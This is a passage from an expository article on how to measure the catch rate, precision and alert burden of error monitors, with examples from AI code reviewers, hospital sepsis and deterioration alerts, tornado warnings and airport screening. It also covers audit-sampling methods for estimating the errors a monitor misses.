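None of these figures is a catch rate. The 36% measures flag volume, which would be high if Codex made many mistakes or if the reviewer flagged too readily. It doesn't show how many of the other 64% contain bugs. The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret, because Codex may make fewer errors, which would lower precision at the same threshold, or people may care less about fixing code they didn't write.

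Trębacz and colleagues use this comparison to check whether the generator is learning to write errors that the reviewer overlooks, which could happen because the two share a model. They take the similar rates as a sign that this isn't happening, while acknowledging that they have no clean way to measure it. The sign is weak because an overlooked error produces no comment, so the share of comments that lead to changes could stay the same while such errors became more common.

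OpenAI's closest measure of a catch rate is a test on known bugs, which an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of them even with little compute, and it found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in code written by Codex. The test excludes any bug the earlier reviewer missed.

### What a change to the code proves

Whether an author changes the code is only rough evidence of whether the comment was right. Some authors change working code to satisfy the reviewer, and others leave a real bug for later. Authors also misjudge comments. Trębacz said in her talk that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong and realized it was right only after an hour of close study.

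Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, followed more than 54,000 comments that an AI reviewer made over a year at the software company Atlassian. Of these, 38.7% led to a change in the code, compared with 44.5% of comments by human reviewers. More than half of the human comments led to no change, and they probably weren't all wrong. So if around half of a monitor's flags lead to a change, the other half are not necessarily false.

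Atlassian calls this rate "similar to precision" and now also tunes its reviewer to raise it. The company trained a filter on more than 50,000 past comments, each labelled by whether it led to a change, and the reviewer posts only comments that pass it. Such a filter favours comments that are easy to act on. It could drop correct warnings about deep design flaws if programmers usually put off fixing them.

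Results also depend heavily on what counts as a successful comment. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on public Python projects, and counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its thread as resolved. Cursor, which sells one of the three reviewers, used a language model to judge whether programmers had addressed each comment by the time they merged the change.

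| Reviewer | Thread marked as resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) | Addressed by merging, according to a language model (Cursor) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 72.9% | 46.7% |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| OpenAI Codex | 54.8% | 45.1% |

Copilot ranks first in one analysis, and Cursor's own product is far ahead in the other. The analyses cover different projects and perhaps different versions, so their different definitions may not explain the whole difference. A buyer can compare two vendors' rates only if both counted the same thing on similar code.

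Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions under comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment and had often already fixed the code. In 67, the developer said the comment was incorrect. In another 112, the code had been written that way on purpose. An unresolved comment is therefore weak evidence of a false flag. These discussions are also unusual, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments got a reply.

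Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. The real share of wrong findings could be much higher if the engineers move on from them without responding, as developers on GitHub do with most comments they don't resolve.

A review comment that everyone agrees was right may not have led to a fix. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less but accepts −3.

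1. A programmer reformats the code. The review tool now shows the comment as outdated, although the function still accepts −3.
2. The programmer adds a check that rejects negative numbers. The reviewer's example now works, but the function still accepts zero.
3. The programmer moves the check to a helper function and corrects it, which fixes the bug.
4. Someone later edits the helper, and the function accepts zero again.

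A count based on outdated comments would record a success at step 1. Alenezi built artificial histories of this kind for 441 bugs and tested a rule that treats a bug as fixed once its comment is outdated. The rule wrongly classified the bug as fixed in 73% of the versions that still contained it. Because the histories are artificial, this figure doesn't show how often the mistake occurs in real projects, but it does show that the commented lines can change without the bug being fixed.

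Vendors also publish flag volumes. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot leaves comments in 71% of reviews, averages about five comments per review, and leaves none in the other 29%, on the principle that "silence is better than noise". GitHub doesn't report how many of the reviews without comments had bugs, so readers can't tell how often silence was right. Volume depends heavily on the size of the change. Anthropic's reviewer finds issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's proposed changes with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool. The extra comments presumably include both bugs that people used to miss and things they hadn't thought worth mentioning.

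Meta keeps a record of the changes that its automated reviewer approves. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that engineers later reverted these changes a third as often as other changes. The comparison favors the automated reviewer, because Meta lets it approve only changes that already look less risky.

### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals eventually learn which patients became seriously ill, including patients whom the monitor never flagged. Their records can therefore include a catch rate.

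The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a company that makes software for hospital records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 7% involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%, compared with the 7% expected from picking stays at random.

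Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about how to label sepsis cases. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Differences in definitions, thresholds and patients may help explain why published results for sepsis alerts vary so much. For emergency departments alone, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites catch rates from 10% to 100% and precision from 5.8% to 54%.

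Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. At each system, they chose the threshold that gave a 60% catch rate.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
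| Score needed for a 60% catch rate | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Burden | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

At the same catch rate, the first version's precision was between 7% and 14%, so the update is an improvement. Comparing precision alone could hide this. The new version's 13% in Michigan is only slightly higher than the old version's 12% from 2021, but the new version caught 60% of cases, compared with 33% for the old one.

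The table also shows why one hospital can't copy another's threshold. A score of 14 gives a 60% catch rate in Michigan, while Emory needs a score of 37 for the same rate. Oregon's warning burden is three times MetroHealth's, but its precision is higher because sepsis is more than three times as common among Oregon's patients.

The study's 60% catch rate leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't give a reliable score in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as misses, the catch rate there is about 42%.

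Sepsis labels have a problem similar to that of code changes. The study counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection). A flag can prompt staff to place those orders, which then help to confirm the flag. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals switched to the new version, so the effect was probably small, but all four hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

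Running the model in shadow mode avoids this problem. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) describe such a test, covering 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Precision was 14.5% when they counted each stay once. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

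The two studies differ on how to reduce the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, which substantially reduces the number of alerts but leaves precision low. Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing alerts for eight hours reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this is probably because early false alerts are common in patients who later develop sepsis, so the silent period covers the hours when an alert would be most useful. A hospital that silences repeat alerts should therefore measure its catch rate with the silencing turned on.

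### What extra catches cost with NEWS2

A hospital can also use its records to calculate how much extra work a lower threshold would create. Pankhurst and colleagues studied NEWS2 in Birmingham while the hospital's live alerts still came from an older score, so the response to NEWS2 alerts hardly affected the results. They found that raising the catch rate by 10 percentage points doubled the number of alerts and increased the number of patients evaluated per event by half.

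Each extra event caught by lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 takes more evaluations than the average of 84 per event at a threshold of 4. Based on the first score of each day, the change raises the number of flags from 13,793 to 26,484 and the number of deaths and intensive-care admissions caught from 268 to 318. That is 12,691 more evaluations for 50 more events, or about 254 for each.

Pankhurst and colleagues assume that each evaluation takes an hour. At the official threshold of 5, responding only to the first score of the day would then take 1.1 full-time clinicians per 100 occupied beds, and responding to every score would take 7.8. They warn that this work would compete with other ways of noticing that a patient needs help, such as a nurse's concern, and precision doesn't measure that effect.

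### P-WIN and its four measures

P-WIN predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest among children in intensive care. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026, *P-WIN deployment*) ran it in shadow mode at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia from January to April 2026. It calculated each patient's risk every half hour, and after an alert it issued no more alerts for that patient for 12 hours. They compared P-WIN with the hospital's existing rule-based tool and with the twice-daily huddles at which staff name the patients they are most worried about.

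| | P-WIN | Existing tool | Staff huddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies with an alert 1 to 24 hours before | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| Precision, by admission | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Precision, by alert | 4% | 3% | 10% |
| Alerts per patient per day | 0.21 | 0.12 | – |

Reporting all four measures makes it much harder to mislead anyone. A doctor can use the 12% figure to see how often a child who triggers an alert goes on to have an emergency that P-WIN caught in time. A nurse can use the 4% figure to see how often an individual alert comes within a day of an emergency. With about 96 patients in the unit, 0.21 alerts per patient per day would be around 20 alerts a day if patients with long and short stays had alerts at similar rates.

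P-WIN produced more alerts than the existing tool, so some of its extra catches came from flagging more. To remove that effect, Tweedy and colleagues raised P-WIN's threshold until both tools produced the same number of alerts. P-WIN then caught 61% of emergencies and the existing tool caught 39%, so most of the advantage came from P-WIN being better at telling emergencies from other cases.

In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold that caught 80% of emergencies in a test on past records, with 0.20 alerts per patient per day. In use, the same threshold caught 73% of emergencies and produced alerts at a similar rate. With only 99 emergencies, the drop in catch rate could be due to chance.

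The same paper also shows that a monitor's results on a standard benchmark can differ greatly from its results in daily use. On a test set in which emergencies made up 7% of the cases, Mehta and colleagues report 1.6 flags per emergency caught two hours ahead. In use, there were about 25 alerts for each correct one. The model's development data included only one randomly chosen moment for each child without an emergency, whereas in a real ward the monitor checks the same child every half hour and can raise a false flag each time.

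The 73% may overstate how useful the warnings would be. Any alert in the day before an emergency counts as a catch, and P-WIN can repeat its alert every 12 hours. Some children had alerts about that often for three days before their emergency, so the last few were certain to fall within that day. Such alerts correctly identify a very sick child, but they give staff little indication of when to prepare. Because staff never saw the alerts, the study can't show whether they would have kept taking them seriously when 24 out of 25 alerts weren't followed by an emergency within a day.

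### Whether false alarms make people ignore true ones

The case for prioritizing precision depends on how recipients respond after many false flags. The laboratory experiments suggest that they respond less often and more slowly, but field evidence is mixed.

The clearest support comes from *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), which studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to computer reminders. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. But the study found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert.

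These results concern the volume and repetition of reminders, not false alarms. A clinician who has already considered and rejected a reminder has good reason to dismiss it the next time. To show that too many reminders cause harm, a study would also have to find that clinicians dismissed more of the reminders they should have accepted.

Air traffic control provides a more direct test, because researchers can check afterwards whether two aircraft were on course to come too close. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts, of which 45% were false. The share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's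 course before the alert sounded.

This conflicts with the laboratory results. The students Dixon and colleagues tested responded much more slowly to true alarms when 44% of alarms were false, nearly the same share as in air traffic control, so precision alone can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that controllers were already following the aircraft on their screens and could judge an alert quickly, while the students had a hard-to-read gauge and a second task to keep up with.

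People who hear a tornado warning usually have much less information of their own, and taking shelter is a nuisance. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false. After adjusting for other differences, it found more casualties where false warnings were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false warnings was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

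Later surveys give conflicting evidence on whether behaviour explains this. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false warnings were less likely to take protective action. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such relationship. Respondents who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would take shelter.

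Both surveys found that people's beliefs about false alarms had little to do with the actual rate in their county. This makes a deliberate decision to distrust warnings a less likely explanation for the extra casualties. People might still fall into a habit of responding less after several false alarms. Areas with more false alarms might also differ in ways the statistics didn't capture, such as how easily residents can reach a safe building. The surveys are limited too, because people may not respond to warnings the way they say they do.

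The evidence suggests that false alarms do the most damage when recipients can't easily check a warning and have to interrupt something else to respond. A programmer reading a code comment falls between the controller and the resident. The programmer can inspect the code, but Trębacz found that checking one comment can take an hour. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether its programmers would ignore more correct comments if the reviewer were noisier. OpenAI could test this by giving some teams a lower threshold than others and comparing how often each group fixes the bugs that the reviewer flags at both thresholds.

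## Estimating the errors that a monitor in use fails to flag

Most people who use a monitor check only the outputs it flags. Every error they confirm is one that the monitor caught, so a catch rate based on their records would be 100% no matter how many errors it missed. In practice, somebody usually comes across a few of the missed errors, which lowers the figure, but it is still too high.

Checking a monitor's flags more carefully doesn't help estimate how many errors it missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases. In both, the monitor flags the same outputs and the same flags are right, but in one case every unflagged output is correct, and in the other every unflagged output is wrong. Because the flags are identical, no calculation based on them can distinguish the two cases.

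*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an AI that labels job advertisements as remote or not. The "remote" label was almost always right, so reading a sample of the advertisements that had it would reveal few errors. But among the kinds of job most likely to be remote, up to 26% of the advertisements without the label were for remote jobs.

### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually give a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only to patients whose first test was abnormal, so they seldom learn which of the other patients were ill. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through an invented example of a clinic that scans 500 people for cancer.

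| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the clinic biopsied three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, weights each result by the number of people it represents. Each biopsy after a normal scan represents 10 people, and each biopsy after an abnormal scan represents 1⅓. The corrected catch rate is 67 out of 117 cancers, or 57%.

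The uncorrected burden is wrong in the other direction, at 42% among people who had a biopsy compared with 9% after the correction. Precision is 67% with or without the correction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision is unbiased if the test result alone determined who got the definitive test.

The catch-rate correction needs the same condition. If the clinic chose the 40 people with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360, which would make the estimate of 50 missed cancers too high. Many studies make no correction. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had verification bias.

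Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem selective labels, after *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. In their example, a court learns whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if the judge grants bail. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail here even when the researcher can see everything that influenced the judge. One reason is that weighting needs at least a few observed outcomes for each kind of defendant, and judges may never release some kinds.

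The same problem arises with a monitor's unflagged outputs if nobody checks any of them. But whoever runs the monitor can usually solve it by checking a random sample, which a court can't do with defendants.

### A random audit of unflagged outputs

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 outputs and flags 500, and reviewers confirm that 300 of the flags are right. The reviewers then check a random 500 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs and find 5 errors. Each output in this audit represents 19 unflagged ones, so the estimate is 5 × 19 = 95 missed errors. The estimated catch rate is 300 ÷ (300 + 95), or 76%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 300 ÷ 305, or 98%.

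The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five errors. The exact 95% interval for the true rate, given 5 errors in 500, is about 0.3% to 2.3%. That means between 31 and 220 missed errors, and a catch rate between 58% and 91%. The usual normal approximation gives a catch rate of 63% to 96%, which is too high at both ends.

The audit measures the error rate among unflagged outputs to within about a percentage point, but the interval for the catch rate is 33 points wide. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes people who sell document-search services to lawyers for quoting a sample's margin of error as if it applied to the catch rate.

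If the reviewers had found no errors in the 500, the monitor might still have missed some. By an approximation called the rule of three, finding none in *n* random checks gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*. With 500 checks, that limit is 0.6%, or 57 missed errors, so the catch rate would be at least 84%. With only 50 checks, there could be as many as 570 missed errors and the catch rate could be as low as 34%.

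Published studies have overlooked this. Cronin and Vickers describe one that reported that a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer had a corrected catch rate of 100%. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the definitive examination. If one person with a negative test had turned out to be ill, the figure would have been 70%.

To show that the monitor in the example catches at least 95% of errors, reviewers would have to check about 1,600 unflagged outputs and find no errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no other way of choosing which outputs to check can reduce this number by much more than two-thirds and still give the same guarantee, even if reviewers choose each output based on what they have already found.

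A low error rate among unflagged outputs doesn't imply a high catch rate. If reviewers had confirmed only 30 of the 500 flags, the same audit would give a catch rate of 24%, although 99% of the unflagged outputs would still be correct. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the general relationship:

error rate among unflagged outputs = overall error rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ (1 − share of outputs flagged)

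If two monitors check the same outputs and flag the same number of them, the one with the higher catch rate misses fewer errors. But when monitors check different outputs, one may miss fewer errors only because its outputs contained fewer.

This estimate assumes that the reviewers judge every output correctly. The imaginary labeller from the section on benchmarks spots 90% of errors and marks 2% of correct outputs as errors. In this audit, that labeller would report about 14 errors instead of 5, and the estimated catch rate would fall to 53%. A second person should recheck every apparent error, although this won't recover errors that the first reviewer overlooked.

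The developers must also finalize the monitor and its threshold before anyone looks at the audit results. If they study the five missed errors and adjust the monitor to catch them, they need a new random sample to measure the adjusted monitor.

### Checking more outputs near the threshold

Missed errors are often most common just below the threshold, so it makes sense to check a larger share of outputs there. This doesn't bias the estimate as long as every unflagged output has a known chance of selection and the calculation weights the results accordingly. For example, if 1,500 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs score just below the threshold, reviewers might check 250 of those and 250 of the other 8,000.

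| Score | Unflagged outputs | Checked | Errors found | Outputs that each check represents | Estimated missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,500 | 250 | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| Well below it | 8,000 | 250 | 1 | 32 | 32 |

The estimate is 104 missed errors and a catch rate of 74%. Treating the 500 checks as one random sample would give 247 missed errors and a catch rate of 55%, because the sample contains far too many outputs from near the threshold.

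If the true error rates in the two groups are 5% and 0.25%, this audit is about as precise as checking 840 outputs at random. It is weakest in the low-scoring group, where each error found counts as 32. Finding no errors there would give an estimated catch rate of 81%, and finding two would give 69%. Skipping that group would be a mistake, because a monitor gives low scores to the errors it fails to recognise at all.

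*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this kind of sampling for estimating how many rule-breaking comments a website leaves up. It notes that poor sorting scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested the method on a tool that finds paragraphs about wages, and the method reduced the spread of the catch-rate estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

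Within each group, reviewers can also make an item's chance of selection depend on its score. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) of Amazon tested this for estimating a classifier's error rate in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. On one set of handwritten digits, the combined method was as precise as a random sample nine times as large, but the gains were much smaller on most other datasets. On breast-cancer data, choosing by score without groups did no better than random sampling and possibly slightly worse. Scores are therefore worth using, but they may not greatly reduce the number of items to review.

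### Planted errors, second reviewers and complaints

A random audit is impractical when errors are so rare that even a large one would find none, or when checking outputs is too expensive. Other methods can estimate the catch rate, but each relies on an assumption that often fails, and when it does, the estimate is usually too high.

| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Plant known errors and count how many the monitor flags | Planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones |
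| Compare the errors that two reviewers find | Each reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it |
| Wait for bug reports or complaints | Missed errors come to light, and someone traces them back to the output |

Airports have planted errors in live use for many years. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. The security officer, who is the monitor here, flags a suspicious bag by pressing a button, and the screen then shows whether the item was planted.

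*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared about 1.2 million of these planted images at a European airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Officers who found more planted items also did better in the covert tests, so planted items are useful for comparing officers or following them over time. But officers found a smaller share of the smuggled items (79%) than of the planted ones. The 79% also depends on what the testers chose to hide, because the odds of finding an item were about one-eighth as high in the most complex tests as in the simplest.

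Planted items sometimes look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), officers judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimated the effect of one common flaw, items lying at an odd angle to everything else. These items were easier to spot, but without the flaw the overall miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Officers may also learn to recognise the stored images. A software company that planted bugs in proposed changes would have similar problems, and would also have to make sure it removed every bug before release.

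The method with two reviewers is called capture-recapture, because biologists developed it to count animals. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to a count of fish in 1896. The mathematician George Pólya suggested it for proofreading in 1975, as Klazar (2025) recounts in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. The formula is:

total errors ≈ errors the first reviewer finds × errors the second finds ÷ errors both find

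If one reviewer finds 60 errors, another finds 50, and 40 errors are found by both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75 errors. Together they found 70, so about 5 remain. If the first reviewer is the monitor, its estimated catch rate is the share of the second reviewer's errors that it also flagged, 40 out of 50.

The estimate is too low when some errors are harder for both reviewers to find than others. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each reviewer finds 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each finds 50 errors, and about 41 of them are found by both, so the formula gives 61 errors instead of 100. A monitor that caught half the errors would appear to have caught 82%.

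In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested several versions of the method on real inspections of software requirements. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. They recommend a version that accounts for some errors being harder to find than others.

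Language models are cheap to use as extra reviewers, but they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items and found that their votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

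Later evidence, such as bug reports and complaints, is easy to collect and concerns real errors. It gives an upper limit on the catch rate. If customers report 20 errors among the unflagged outputs in the worked example, the catch rate can't be higher than 300 out of 320, or 94%. It could be much lower, because many errors are never reported. *Trust but verify* compared routine reports of complications after circumcisions in Zimbabwe with closer checks. At six sites, the routine reports could have missed about 3,400 complications over three years, with a 95% interval from about 1,500 to 8,100. Reports also arrive late. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a study of complaints and legal claims about hospital care during 2004, notes that some may have been filed after its count ended.

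Bug reports can also be used to estimate how likely users are to run into a bug that nobody has reported yet. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) does this by dividing the number of bugs that users have met exactly once by the total number of encounters. If users have run into bugs 1,000 times and 12 of the bugs have come up only once, about 1.2% of future encounters will be with a new bug. This estimate doesn't measure how many rare bugs remain, so it can't give a catch rate.

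### When a flag changes its own label

A correct warning can look like a false one if someone acts on it and prevents the problem. Suppose 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate without extra care. A monitor flags 80 of them, along with 80 patients who would have been fine. The table compares what the hospital's records would contain if staff ignored the flags with what they would contain if staff responded and prevented half of the deteriorations among flagged patients.

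| | Staff ignore the flags | Staff prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who don't | 80 | 120 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent catch rate | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent precision | 50% | 25% |

The monitor is the same in both columns, but it looks worse when staff make good use of it. If they prevented every deterioration among flagged patients, its apparent catch rate and precision would both be zero. A flag can also look correct because of how staff respond to it. For example, the sepsis alerts could prompt antibiotic orders, which then helped to confirm the alerts.

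For many monitors, the evaluator can easily avoid this problem. If the monitor checks code or written answers, the evaluator can save each output as it was when the monitor checked it and have someone judge that version, so fixing a bug afterwards doesn't change the label. The problem remains when the label depends on what happened later, such as whether the patient deteriorated or the program crashed.

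Retraining the monitor on the distorted labels does further damage, because it trains the monitor to treat the patients whom staff saved as false alarms. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that both change outcomes and determine which outcomes anyone sees. It shows that repeatedly retraining on only the visible outcomes can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the one that full information would produce.

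### Shadow mode and withheld flags

In shadow mode, the monitor runs on real outputs and records its flags, but nobody sees them, so they can't change what happens. The hospitals in Philadelphia and Boston tested their warning systems this way, and Penda's clinics in Nairobi have also used shadow mode. Evaluators can also compare several thresholds on the same outputs, since the monitor can record a score for each one.

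Shadow mode doesn't reveal missed errors unless someone audits the unflagged outputs or follows up every case. It also doesn't show how recipients will respond to warnings, and its results become less relevant once the monitor goes live, because recipients may start making different errors. If an older warning system is still running, its alerts can prevent some of the bad outcomes and distort the labels in the same way.

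After launch, an evaluator can keep measuring a monitor's precision and catch rate by withholding a small random share of its flags. If the hospital in the example withheld 10% of its 160 flags, about 16 patients would get ordinary care, and about 8 of them would deteriorate. That gives a precision of 50%, the same as if nobody responded to the monitor. Each withheld flag represents 10, so the 8 patients represent 80 correct flags. Adding the 20 unflagged patients who deteriorated brings the total to 100, which gives the true catch rate of 80%. Sixteen patients are far too few for a reliable estimate, so the hospital would have to withhold flags for a long time. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) mentions the same kind of weighting as a remedy in predictive policing, where police find crimes only in the places they are sent, and a model trained on those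 crimes can keep sending them to the same places.

Withholding flags may harm patients. In the example, 8 patients deteriorate, and a flag might have helped half of them. Withholding is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether flags do more good than harm, or when a missed error is easy to fix. It is not acceptable to hide a warning about a likely fatal overdose from a doctor just to measure precision. An ethics committee could approve a safer design in such cases, such as sending the withheld flag to a second clinician who can step in before the patient is harmed. A software company can hold back the monitor's comment while the programmer finishes the change, then show it before the code goes live.

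If even that is too risky, experts can use the records to judge what would have happened without the response. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes can be observed. It scores the model separately on patients with known outcomes and patients whose outcomes the experts had to guess, which shows how much the result depends on the guesses.

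## Controlled trials: whether flagging errors improves results

A controlled trial compares people who receive a monitor's flags with similar people who don't. It measures the combined effect of the monitor and how recipients respond to it, which can't be calculated from catch rate and warning burden alone. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 errors, recipients correct 40 of those, and 4 of the corrections each prevent a harm. The monitor may also cause harm if recipients act on false flags or lose time to them.

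Researchers have tested AI Consult twice in Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. One study checked clinicians' notes and found fewer errors with AI Consult. The other followed patients for two weeks and found no clear difference in their outcomes.

### Fewer errors in the notes

AI Consult gives a green, yellow or red verdict. Only red interrupts the clinician, and Penda reserves it for problems that are likely or severe. An early design had only the red pop-ups, so it could not raise moderate problems without interrupting the clinician. It also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

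Much of the later work aimed to prevent alert fatigue. Penda rewrote the prompt so that the tool would stop requesting tests its clinics couldn't do. It also fixed a fault in which closing a red pop-up triggered a check of the section the clinician was still typing, which produced another pop-up. Timing also mattered, because when the tool checked a visit only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

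Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. AI Consult ran for all clinicians, but only a random half in each clinic saw its output. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits on five-point scales, without knowing which visits had used AI Consult. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

After a first month to get used to AI Consult, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and a treatment error in about 57%. The tool therefore prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

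Visits with AI Consult also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. At that rate, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, although other errors were also avoided in that time. OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### How well the colours matched the physicians' ratings

The table compares AI Consult's last verdict on each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings.

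| Last verdict | Diagnosis judged wrong | Treatment judged wrong | Choice of tests judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours distinguished good from bad diagnoses and treatments to some extent, but not good from bad choices of tests. These figures don't measure the precision of AI Consult's first warnings, because a clinician who fixed a problem after a red flag would usually have ended the visit with a yellow or green flag.

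The widths of the published confidence intervals suggest roughly 300 red, 1,400 yellow and 1,200 green verdicts on diagnosis. If so, only about 16% of the diagnoses that were still wrong at the end of a visit had a red verdict. About 72% had a red or yellow verdict, but so did just over half of the correct diagnoses.

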